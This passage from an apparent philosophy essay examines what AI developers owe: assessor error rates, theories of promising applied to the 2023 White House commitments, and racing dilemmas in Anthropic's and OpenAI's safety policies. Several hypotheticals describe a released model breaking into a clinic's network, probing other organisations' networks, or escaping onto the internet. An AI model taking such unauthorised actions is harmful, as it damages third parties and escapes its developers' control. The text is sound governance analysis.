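| Release everything | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Release what the self-interested assessor passes | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Release what the independent assessor passes | 1 | 9 | 1.45 |

If only the self-interested assessor is available, the best rule is to withhold every model, including those he passes. He passes 95 models, five of which are dangerous, and releasing them all would produce a loss of 500, compared with 450 for withholding them. The independent assessor passes 82 models, only one of which is dangerous. Releasing those would produce a loss of 100, compared with 405 for withholding them, so if she is the assessor, releasing the models she passes is better than withholding everything.

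She will annoy developers, because half of the 18 models she fails are safe, and a company that protests will be right about half the time. She should still fail all 18, because releasing them would cause a loss of 900, while withholding them causes a loss of only 45.

Nobody in the example changes their mind about how bad a dangerous release is. This is also a reason to resist the conclusion Rubin draws from Buchanan's work, that the morality of war and its institutions are so deeply integrated that no precise line separates them. The best rule here depends on both how bad the outcomes are and the error rates, but the two are easy to tell apart. For example, a critic could dispute the values by arguing that 100 is too low, or dispute the institution by arguing that the independent assessor misses 30 per cent.

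The flat ban beats the self-interested assessor only narrowly. If one model in 20 were dangerous, the ban would do worse, with an average loss of 4.75 per model against 2.5 for relying on him. Higher stakes can also make the ban better than relying on the independent assessor. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the average loss per model would be 10.45 with her and 4.5 with the ban. She would then be the better choice only if she missed no more than about 4 per cent of dangerous models. Accountability that is good enough for moderate harms may be far too weak for terrible ones, which is also why Lister demands near-certainty before a preventive war.

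The calculation leaves out the cost of the assessment. The independent assessor saves 3.05 per model compared with the ban, so she isn't worth hiring if each assessment costs more than that. The calculation also assumes that the rule doesn't affect what companies build. Under a flat ban they might stop developing models, and under a lenient assessor they might develop riskier ones. It ignores options between releasing a model and withholding it, such as offering it to a few customers under supervision. It also doesn't address whether the assessor has legitimacy, which requires more than accuracy.

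Someone also has to estimate the error rates. A self-interested assessor will probably say that he misses very little, and he may believe it. A legislature that takes his word will choose the wrong rule. Choosing between rules therefore raises the same problem as applying them, and an assessor's record is more useful if outsiders can check it.

Most seriously, the sum leaves out the fact that the losses fall on different people. The developer and its customers lose the 5 when a safe model is withheld, while strangers may suffer most of the 100. Anyone who thinks those strangers have a right not to be exposed to such risks will object to adding the two losses together, whatever their sizes.

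Suppose we replace the calculation with a right that people have, that no more than one released model in 100 be dangerous. This cap is as arbitrary as any other risk threshold. One in 82 of the models the independent assessor passes is dangerous, so she narrowly exceeds the cap and the ban stays. If she missed only 5 per cent of dangerous models, about one released model in 160 would be dangerous, and the ban could go. So even when the right is fixed, the rule that respects it depends on who does the testing.

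Other rights don't depend on who applies the rule. More accurate officials would make telishment safer, but it would still be wrong for them to hang a man they knew to be innocent. Similarly, a better assessor still couldn't justify releasing a model she knew would help someone kill.

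## What a company owes before and after it makes a pledge

A company that has never signed a safety pledge would still do wrong by releasing a model it knew would help someone kill. Signing a pledge might add to the company's obligations, or it might only put existing ones in writing.

### Duties that need no signature

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the best-known international statement of what companies owe people, with or without a pledge. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any harm to those rights that they are involved in. According to the official commentary, this responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond obeying national law. So a mining company should not drive villagers off their land just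 because the local government can't or won't protect them. The commentary on Principle 12 adds that the responsibility is distinct from legal liability and enforcement.

This is narrower than the separability claim. The responsibility survives a state's failure, but its content still depends on other institutions, because the rights that companies should respect are, at a minimum, those in a list of documents that the UN and the International Labour Organization adopted. The text also says that states "must" protect human rights while companies "should" respect them, and it creates no new obligations in international law. The commentary calls the responsibility a "global standard of expected conduct", but people also expect things that nobody strictly owes them, such as a tip. The UN's endorsement shows that many governments accept such a standard, but justifying it still requires an argument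 about why it is wrong to endanger people.

The principles are more helpful on what a developer would have to do. They distinguish between harm a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm linked to its products only through a business relationship. If a model breaks into a clinic's network during a test, the developer has caused the harm and should have prevented it. If a customer uses the model to plan the break-in, the developer may have contributed. It should then end its contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the customer, for example by closing the account.

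A company should assess a product's risks before launching it, and again as circumstances change. It should consult the people the product might affect or, if that isn't possible, independent experts. More severe harms call for more care, and severity depends partly on whether anyone can undo the damage. Small firms get some leeway, but not if their products can do great harm, so a start-up with 50 employees and a dangerous model would have to take extensive precautions.

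Good work elsewhere doesn't make up for a failure. A developer whose models help chemists find cancer drugs must still be careful with its next release.

### Whether companies have human rights duties

In *Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* (2016), the business ethicist Denis Arnold argues that companies have duties to respect basic human rights. One of his grounds is human agency. People can't do much with their lives without liberty, physical security and enough to live on, and a company, like a government, can take these away. His other ground is a kind of social contract. He also notes that most governments and mainstream business organisations have endorsed the expectation that companies will respect human rights.

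Hsieh (2015), in *Should Business Have Human Rights Obligations?*, argues against giving companies human rights obligations. He follows Buchanan in treating equal status as central to human rights, and he thinks states have a special role in securing it. A government that closed its courts to some residents would mark them as inferior, but a bakery doesn't do that by delivering only to certain streets. Giving the bakery the government's duties would blur the difference between the two.

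Arnold and Hsieh also disagree about what human rights are. *Business Responsibilities for Human Rights* (Hsieh, 2017) describes two approaches. The "moral" approach treats human rights as basic rights that people have before any institution exists. The "institutional" approach starts from the Universal Declaration and later documents, which assign the duties primarily to states. Arnold takes the moral approach and Hsieh the institutional one.

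Arnold objects that Hsieh's view would leave firms free to discriminate by race, sex or caste, or to neglect their workers' safety. Hsieh answers that he never denied that businesses have responsibilities in relation to human rights. Arnold denies that he is asking companies to act like states. He says that the UN drafters took care to separate the roles of companies and states, and that companies have more limited obligations, mainly to people they deal with or affect.

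For most safety norms, it matters little whether companies have human rights duties. If I poison your well, you can complain whether or not private citizens have such duties, and so can a clinic if a model wrecks its network. The question matters more for norms about equal treatment, such as a duty to check whether a model discriminates against some of its users. Even there, Hsieh's contrast between companies and states may weaken as companies grow. He mentions Florian Wettstein's argument that multinationals have human rights obligations because they are authorities in fact, if not in law. A developer whose model screens job applicants for half the employers in a country would be closer to a government than to a small business.

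### How a promise could create a duty

Before a company signs anything, its duties leave many details unsettled. It must test a dangerous model, for example, but it isn't obviously required to let outsiders run the test. If a pledge binds the company to allow outside testing, something about making the pledge must explain why.

David Hume was suspicious of such explanations. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that without a convention of promising, promises would make no sense, and would create no obligation even if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes his comparison of promising with transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. Hume's own explanation was that everyone gains from a practice of giving and keeping one's word, and people come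 to disapprove of those who break theirs.

Rawls based the duty to keep promises on fairness. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argued that someone who voluntarily takes advantage of a just practice has to follow its rules. A company that benefits from the trust people place in promises, and then breaks its own, is free-riding on everyone who keeps theirs.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people have a natural power to bind themselves, without needing a social practice, because it is desirable that they have it. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, Murphy (2025) assumes that Hume was right that a practice is needed, and objects that a power doesn't exist just because it would be good to have. Legislators can reason from what would be useful because the rules they pass take effect, but a philosopher who identifies a useful moral rule has not brought it into force. Similarly, it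 would be useful if companies could bind themselves to safety at a signing ceremony, but that doesn't show that they can.

Murphy supports this with an example of two farmers, Kurt and Bert, who agree one Sunday to swap a day's work. Kurt will help Bert on Monday, and Bert will repay him on Tuesday. But that evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, so he calls off the deal. Bert is no worse off than he was before the deal, and Kurt saves a day's work. If Kurt still ought to keep his word, the reason can't be what the two men stand to gain or lose. Murphy thinks the reason is the benefits of the general practice.

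Murphy contrasts this with a case from Neil MacCormick. Jones is on a beach with the tide coming in, and he has just enough time to run to a path up the cliff. Macdonald catches his eye and starts lowering a rope, so Jones waits for it. Macdonald now has a duty to hold on to the rope, although he has promised nothing, because Jones gave up his other way out. Murphy says this duty would exist even if they were the last two people alive.

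If he is right, a pledge can create duties that depend on institutions to different degrees. A company's duty to do what it promised depends on the practice of promising, but its duty to people who gave up other precautions because of the promise does not. Even the first duty doesn't support the slogan that an unenforced rule is empty, since people keep many promises that nobody could enforce.

T. M. Scanlon thinks the practice view misidentifies the victim. If I promise to drive you to the airport and don't turn up, I have wronged you, not the practice of promising. On his account, the duty arises when I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing you want to be assured of it, and we both understand what I am doing. I must then do it unless you agree otherwise or I have a special justification. If I don't, I wrong you even if you lose nothing by relying on me, because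 the wrong lies in disappointing the expectation I created.

Critics say Scanlon's account is circular. Suppose a hospital manager wonders whether to believe a developer that promises to have its model tested. The obvious reason to believe it is that the promise obliges the developer to do the testing, but on Scanlon's account the developer isn't obliged until she believes it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace therefore combined the two views in 2003. An existing practice of keeping promises gives the manager a reason to trust the developer, and once she trusts it, breaking the promise would wrong her in particular.

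This combination seems the most convincing of the three, but it has trouble with the same case as Scanlon's view. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If the duty depends on the other person's expectations, the pal may have no duty to keep his new promise. A company could likewise reduce what it owes by being unreliable, which can't be right. The practice view handles this better, because under its rules the pal has promised whether or not anyone believes him.

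### Other people's commitments

Laura Valentini offers a more general explanation in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023). According to Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, she looks for one principle behind whatever obligations people have to follow social norms, from queueing to obeying the law. She proposes respect for agency, since under certain conditions I fail to respect other people as agents if I ignore a norm they have committed themselves to. Someone who pushes into a queue in England would therefore wrong the people who support queueing.

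Adams, an American who lived in Germany, kept crossing the road against the lights there despite the locals' barbed comments. He thinks the comments were fair, since he was breaking a norm and perhaps being rude, but he doesn't think he violated anybody's moral rights. Similarly, a queue-jumper may just be a jerk, and Adams sees no need to treat every such failing as a moral wrong against someone.

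He also objects that Valentini's view implies too many wrongs. On her view, if he stole a pen from his colleague Sam in a reasonably just world, he would wrong Sam as the pen's owner, every fellow citizen who supports the law, and perhaps billions of people who support the international order behind it.

A large number of very small wrongs is not absurd in itself. Someone who cheats on her taxes plausibly wrongs each of millions of taxpayers by a fraction of a penny. Adams's other objection is stronger. If a company pledges to publish a report by Friday and publishes it on Monday, people may reasonably call the company sloppy, but it would be odd for everyone who supports prompt reporting to say that it had violated their rights. Releasing a dangerous model is morally wrong mainly because it endangers people, who would have a complaint even if nobody else were committed to the norm.

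### One clause, read three ways

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". Independent experts would do part of the testing, which would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and broader effects on society.

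Suppose one of the seven companies has its own staff test a new model for two months, then cancels the outside test to meet a launch date. A hospital bought access to the model because its manager had read the clause. A month after the launch, while working for another customer, the model breaks into the network of a small clinic where nobody has heard of the commitments.

What the company has done wrong depends partly on whether the clause is a promise, a statement of current policy or an acknowledgement of a duty the company already had. The wording doesn't settle this. "Commit" sounds like a promise, but the same document states that companies "have a responsibility to ensure their products are safe", which sounds like an existing duty. A company's lawyers would probably prefer to call the clause a policy.

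If it is a promise, the accounts of promising disagree about who can complain that there was no outside test:

| Account | Whom the breach wrongs | Who can release the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hume, as Murphy develops him | Nobody just for having received the promise | Whoever received it, under the rules of the practice |
| Rawls | Everyone who upholds the practice of promising | Whoever received it, under the rules of the practice |
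| Scanlon | People the company deliberately led to expect the test | Each of those people, for herself |
| Kolodny and Wallace | The same people, who trusted the company because of the practice | Each of those people, for herself |
| Valentini | Everyone committed to the norm | Its supporters together, by giving it up |

The company may not rewrite the clause alone under any of these accounts. It is less clear who received the promise. The government obtained it, so perhaps a later president could release all seven companies from it. But the companies made the promise in public and for the public's benefit, and it would be strange if a president's change of mind meant that the hospital manager no longer had a valid complaint.

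Scanlon's account protects her better, but it makes it almost impossible for a company to be released from its pledge, since no company could get the consent of everyone it had assured. The account is more plausible if people's expectations have limits. A sensible reader of the clause would expect outside testing before the next several releases, but she wouldn't expect the same arrangement to still be in place in 2050 regardless of what governments had done by then.

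The clinic has no special complaint under any of these accounts, because it neither expected anything from the company nor relied on it. Rawls and Valentini could count the clinic's staff among the people who uphold the relevant practice or norm, but then the staff would have the same complaint as millions of others whose computers are fine.

If the clause only states current policy, the company owes less. A shop that advertises late opening on Thursdays hasn't promised to do it forever, and it doesn't need its customers' permission to stop. The company may likewise change its policy without anyone's permission, but it may not lie about the policy or let people keep relying on it after the company has dropped it. The hospital would therefore have a complaint if the company skipped the test and left the clause on its website. The practice accounts of promising add no further obligation, because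 there is no promise. Valentini's view would add one only if outside testing had become a norm to which other people were committed.

How much a company owes to people who rely on a mere statement depends on how it made the statement. Murphy imagines Bruce Springsteen telling a passing stranger that he will play Bondi Beach in January. The news spreads, and thousands of fans buy expensive, nonrefundable tickets to Australia. A few days later he changes his mind. Murphy doesn't think he has to pay for their flights, because he spoke casually and nobody had announced a tour. A company that sends its chief executive to the White House to announce its testing policy is not speaking casually, and it wants customers to take notice. If it changes the policy, it should warn them while they can still switch to another product, which for the hospital means before it has rebuilt its records system around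 the model.

The third reading accounts for what the company owes the clinic. If the clause acknowledges a duty the company already had, skipping a necessary test wrongs whoever the model endangers, including people who have never heard of the company. Neither a president nor the hospital manager can excuse the company from that duty. People at risk could accept the risk to themselves, but, as Murphy points out, a person can normally withdraw her consent.

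Under the UN's Principle 16, each company should express its commitment to respecting human rights in a public statement approved at its most senior level. The statement sets out a responsibility the company already has, and the September 2026 accord begins in much the same way. A company may revise such a text whenever it likes, but doing so doesn't change its duty. Similarly, if Mary gives John a note acknowledging that she owes him £100, she still owes him the money if she later tears it up.

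Mistakenly acknowledging a duty also doesn't create one. If Mary had owed only £60, writing £100 on the note would not by itself have made her owe £40 more. Similarly, a developer has to test a powerful model with or without a pledge, but it may have had no duty to bring in outsiders. The clause's commitment to internal testing may therefore mostly acknowledge an existing duty, while its commitment to external testing, if it binds the company, does so because the company gave its word or led people to rely on it.

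### Pledges that are vague or easy to withdraw

A sceptic might object that the clause is too vague to bind anyone. It sets no minimum length for a test and doesn't define an independent expert, so a company could hire a friendly consultant for an afternoon and call that external testing.

But a commitment can be vague about many cases and clear about others. The company that cancelled its outside test had no external testing at all, so it broke the clause on any reading. It is harder to say whether the afternoon with the consultant counts as external testing. The last of the eight commitments, by contrast, is to develop and deploy AI to "help address society's greatest challenges". It is hard to see how an AI company could break that one while it is still operating. The sceptic is right about some of the commitments, and one has to check each of them to find out which.

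Vague wording also protects a company less on Scanlon's account than on Hume's or Rawls's. Hume and Rawls derive the duty to keep a promise from the rules of a practice, so the words matter a great deal, and a company that chose weak words has promised little. Scanlon derives the duty from the expectations that the company deliberately created. If an executive knows that the public will take "external testing" to mean a serious examination, and wants them to, the executive owes them one even if the pledge's wording would allow less.

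A different objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge whenever it likes. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody could be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". If a company may cancel its pledge as soon as it wants to break it, the pledge looks like a promise the company has made to itself.

Some philosophers disagree with Hobbes by comparing such commitments to vows and oaths. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath can bind even if it isn't owed to any particular person, and Alida Liberman argues that some vows can't be revoked. These arguments might explain how a doctor's oath binds her, but companies rarely present their safety policies as irrevocable, and many of these policies allow for revision.

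Making a commitment voluntarily doesn't give a company the right to revoke it at will, although the objection assumes it does. A neighbour who volunteers to hold your ladder was free to refuse, but he may not walk away while you are on the roof. No law required the companies to make the 2023 commitments, and in that sense they were voluntary. But the White House text contains no clause that lets a company withdraw unilaterally, and a company can't simply assume one.

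A pledge that allows revision can still create a duty. If a company promises outside testing until it has given 90 days' notice of a change, it is bound for at least 90 days. If it may change the policy instantly, it must still announce the change before it releases the untested model, so that the hospital can decide whether to buy it. This duty is limited, and it doesn't help the clinic. A pledge that the company may drop without telling anyone creates no new duty, so Hobbes's argument succeeds against it.

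Even then, withdrawing the pledge can't cancel a duty that existed before it. If the company deletes the testing clause on Monday and releases a powerful model without testing it on Tuesday, it has broken no promise, but it has endangered the clinic as much as it would have the week before.

This reply protects only what the company owed anyway, which is less than a supporter of pledges might hope. A company that drops its pledge can also drop the dates, public reports and perhaps outside testers it promised. But it still has to find out whether its model is dangerous, and its old pledge is evidence about what that takes. If it once thought that its own staff might miss something, it should be able to explain what has changed. Needing to meet a launch date isn't a good enough reason, but the company might have a better one, such as that outside testers examined its last ten models and found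 nothing its staff had missed.

The earlier duty also limits how far keeping a pledge can excuse a company. The UN commentary warns companies not to assume that careful checks will, by themselves, fully absolve them of liability for harm. Suppose the developer had gone ahead with the outside test and the model had passed, but one of its own engineers had seen the model probing other organisations' networks and told her manager. The developer would have kept its pledge but still wronged the clinic by releasing the model.

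## Whether a safety duty still binds when competitors ignore it

A developer that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that spends three days. Companies often cite this risk to justify doing less than they think the whole industry should do. They rarely make clear whether they mean that the duty has lapsed or just that it has become expensive to meet.

### Going first

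Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of refusing to follow moral rules before others do. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that the laws of nature, such as keeping agreements, always bind people in conscience, meaning that people must want everyone to follow them. But they have to act on these laws only where it is safe. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". Hobbes thought the point of these laws was to keep people alive, so they couldn't require anyone to bring about his own ruin.

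The excuse that others don't comply has limits. Hobbes held that anyone who has enough assurance that others will comply, but doesn't comply himself, is seeking war. He also thought it unreasonable to break a bargain after the other side has done its part. In a note to his earlier book *De Cive*, he wrote that some natural laws hold even in wartime, such as those against drunkenness and cruelty, which don't help anyone survive. He also held that people must seek peace as far as they can hope to get it.

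To use Hobbes's excuse, a company that skips a safety test because its rivals skip it would therefore have to show that testing would ruin it, not just cost it some sales. It would also have to want a rule that bound everybody, so it couldn't use the excuse if it lobbied against a law requiring all developers to test.

Hobbes was also thinking of people who need to protect themselves from each other, whereas a company that skips a test mostly endangers third parties that have never threatened it, such as a clinic. He would have allowed even this in a state of nature, because he thought everyone there had a right to whatever they judged necessary for survival. But AI companies have a government and courts to protect them.

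In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described an assurance problem, in which each person will do her part in a fair scheme as long as the others do theirs, but can't be sure that they will. People who share a sense of justice can still distrust each other, so even a decent society may need penalties to reassure those who want to comply. Rawls distinguished this from the isolation problem, in which people decide separately and each makes the best choice given what the others do, but all end up worse off than they could have been.

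He also thought people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions that exist, and to help establish ones that don't if the burden on themselves isn't too great. So someone who can't trust others to comply may still have a duty to help establish such institutions.

### Fair shares

Other people's failures might also make a duty larger. Suppose ten people could each give $100 to buy a village a $1,000 water pump, and five of them refuse. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), denied that the other five must then give $200 each. He saw the duty to help people as a shared project, so nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Each of the five still owes $100, though, and since $500 won't buy the pump, they should spend it on whatever else would do the most good.

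Murphy's limit has an awkward consequence. If two adults come across two drowning children and one walks away, the other seems to have done her share once she has saved one child, even if saving the second would only get her sleeves wet. Most people would say she must save both.

Murphy proposed the limit for duties to help, and the duty not to endanger people isn't a share of a common project. If nine drivers speed past a school, the tenth still has to slow down, because slowing down protects the child in front of her car. One way to tell the two kinds of duty apart is to ask whether complying would still protect the people owed the duty if nobody else complied.

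Other people's behaviour can still affect what the duty not to endanger people requires. If a lorry is close behind the driver and she brakes hard, it might push her car into the crossing, so she should slow down gradually. She has the same duty as before, but the lorry has changed the safest way to fulfil it. If her only worry was that speeding drivers would get to work before her, their behaviour wouldn't change what the duty requires.

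Safety norms in AI include both kinds of duty. Paying for a shared testing laboratory is a contribution to a common project, while refusing to release a model that attacks clinics is a duty not to endanger people. A norm to develop AI more slowly combines the two. One company that slows down may do little to stop the industry as a whole from developing models faster than it learns to control them, but it can reduce the risk of losing control of its own models without anyone else's cooperation.

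### Two games

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back a new model for testing or race to release it. The table gives invented payoffs for one company in two versions of the situation. Its rival has the same choices and payoffs.

| The company's choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

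In the assurance game, each company does best if both restrain, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry more. Each company gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets nothing and its rival gets 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. If each company thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to restrain, both will race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both restrained.

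An outside auditor could fix this without punishing anyone, by convincing each company that the other really is testing its model. This gets harder with more companies. If a company needs all five of its rivals to show restraint, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that they all will is 59 per cent. Each rival's chance would have to be about 92 per cent for the company to do better by showing restraint too.

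If the reward for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner gets a lasting lead, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to restrain itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of Rawls's isolation problem. An auditor's report can't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will restrain itself still gains by racing.

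The payoffs have to change. A fine of 1.5 for racing would turn the situation back into an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too. If the fine were more than 2, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Repeating the game can have a similar effect. Suppose the companies make this choice every year, and a company that races once can expect its rival to race in every later year. By racing, it gains 1 this year and loses 2 in each year after that. Restraint is then in the company's interest if it cares about each year at least a third as much as the year before. This might work for ordinary product releases, but it fails if a company thinks winning one round would put it permanently ahead.

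These calculations predict what companies will do if they care only about the payoffs in the table, which don't include the clinic's losses. Two factories that dump waste in a river may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but each still wrongs the people downstream.

The payoffs also depend on what a company's directors care about. If they minded endangering strangers as much as paying a fine of 1.5, the company would behave as it would under the fine. So we can't infer from the payoffs whether the directors *ought* to mind.

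A competitor that restrains itself while others don't gets a payoff of 0, which makes restraint a sacrifice, but still possible. A restaurant that can't afford to keep its kitchen clean has to close, even if the restaurant across the street is just as dirty.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

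Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company adds that this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

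Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It will promote the more ambitious industry recommendations but won't commit to following them alone.

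An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it does.
- If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
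- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The first commitment is sensible for a company in the assurance game, since Anthropic promises to restrain itself if everyone else does. But the commitment applies only with strong evidence about every competitor, so one careless or secretive company could keep it from ever taking effect.

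Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was also conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This allowance was in a footnote, but many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

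The rewrite mainly changed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same decision when Anthropic knows what its competitors are doing. When it doesn't, the new policy favours going ahead rather than holding back, as the old one did.

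Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competitors. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The government had moved slowly on AI safety. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a report from the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

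Ambiguous test results are a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it responded to them cautiously. If a model can't be guarded properly, that justifies dropping a promise to guard it more than it justifies building the model anyway. RAND's remark about impossibility also referred to its highest security level. The level below, which would protect a model against theft by states, now also appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

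Anthropic writes that what matters from society's perspective is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". That is a good way to think about a shared burden, such as slowing down the whole industry. But if thieves steal Anthropic's model and use it to attack a hospital, Anthropic's own security will have failed, and the hospital will be harmed however well other companies guarded their models. Anthropic's policy seems to separate commitments from recommendations by what one company can manage alone, which isn't the same as separating duties not to endanger people from duties to share a burden.

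In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits it for doing so openly instead of silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, then warmed to it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. The new one requires regular public reports on risk, even when the company decides to go ahead. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

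Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Hobbes and Rawls would probably agree, since both expect someone who won't act first to help create the conditions in which everyone can act together. In March, Williams and Freund thought the company wasn't doing enough to bring this about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for legislation that would bind every frontier developer.

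Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This wording expresses an attitude more than a promise, so it commits the company to little.

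### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI addressed the same problem in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks from its models. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism.

OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI later confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

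These conditions make the clause more defensible than an unconditional right to copy a careless rival, since OpenAI is not allowed to relax its safeguards just because it is losing customers. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Being more protective than the least careful company is also a low standard if that company has almost no safeguards.

The condition about overall risk matters most, but it depends on what OpenAI compares the adjustment with. Suppose five companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each increases the existing risk by 10 per cent. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total risk by 61 per cent.

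The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example of this mistake in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, with a hundred beans on each plate. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, he has obviously done wrong. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. OpenAI could avoid the mistake by asking what would happen if every developer used the same clause.

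### Whether others will build it anyway

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on a claim about total risk, often expressed as "others will build it anyway". The claim may be true and still not justify a release.

Suppose a rival has released a poorly guarded model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe next year. If a company then releases its own model, with a separate 1 per cent chance of causing one, the total risk rises to about 3 per cent. The company's release puts people in more danger even though the rival's model is already available.

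The argument works better when one model replaces another. If the only danger comes from criminals, and the rival's model already helps them as much as the new one would, the new model adds no risk. It could even reduce the risk by attracting some of the rival's dangerous users to a product with better safeguards. But a release makes people safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. If it cut the rival's risk from 2 per cent to 1 but carried a 1 per cent risk of its own, the total would still be almost 2 per cent.

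A company will find it hard to reduce total risk by drawing users away from a less careful rival. Criminals have the least reason to switch to a model with better safeguards, so the company could attract half of its rival's customers but few of its rival's criminals. Accident risks add up, so if two companies each run an experiment in which a model might escape onto the internet, the public faces both risks. A release can also lead the rival to speed up.

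The company's estimates are also suspect because a company that wants to go ahead benefits from claiming that a rival would do so anyway. If the rival makes the same claim, each can cite the other to justify going ahead, even though both might have stopped if either had.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's whole strategy by its effect on total risk. He argues that a careful company can make AI safer than it would be without that company, because rivals copy its safety methods and compete for employees who value them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in those practices. But he admits that this "race to the top" works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

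Some evidence supports the helpful effect. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and these frameworks later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. The harmful effect is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how the last six years would have gone without Anthropic. So it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic has improved its competitors' safety practices but to remain unsure whether it has reduced total risk.

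The argument also supports some activities better than others. Publishing a safety technique could help even if Anthropic were far behind its rivals. Training a more powerful model needs a separate defence, because it is the activity most likely to make those rivals hurry.

Who bears the risk matters, as well as the total. Imagine that a release would prevent three deaths among one model's users and cause two among people who had been in no danger. It would save one life overall, but the two people could still object that the company had no right to trade their lives for other people's. They would have much less to complain about if the release made everyone safer, including them.

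Amodei doesn't always reason about totals. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He doesn't make that conditional on what competitors do. The commitment fits the duty not to endanger people better than the collective action argument does, though it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes.

### Pacing and antitrust law

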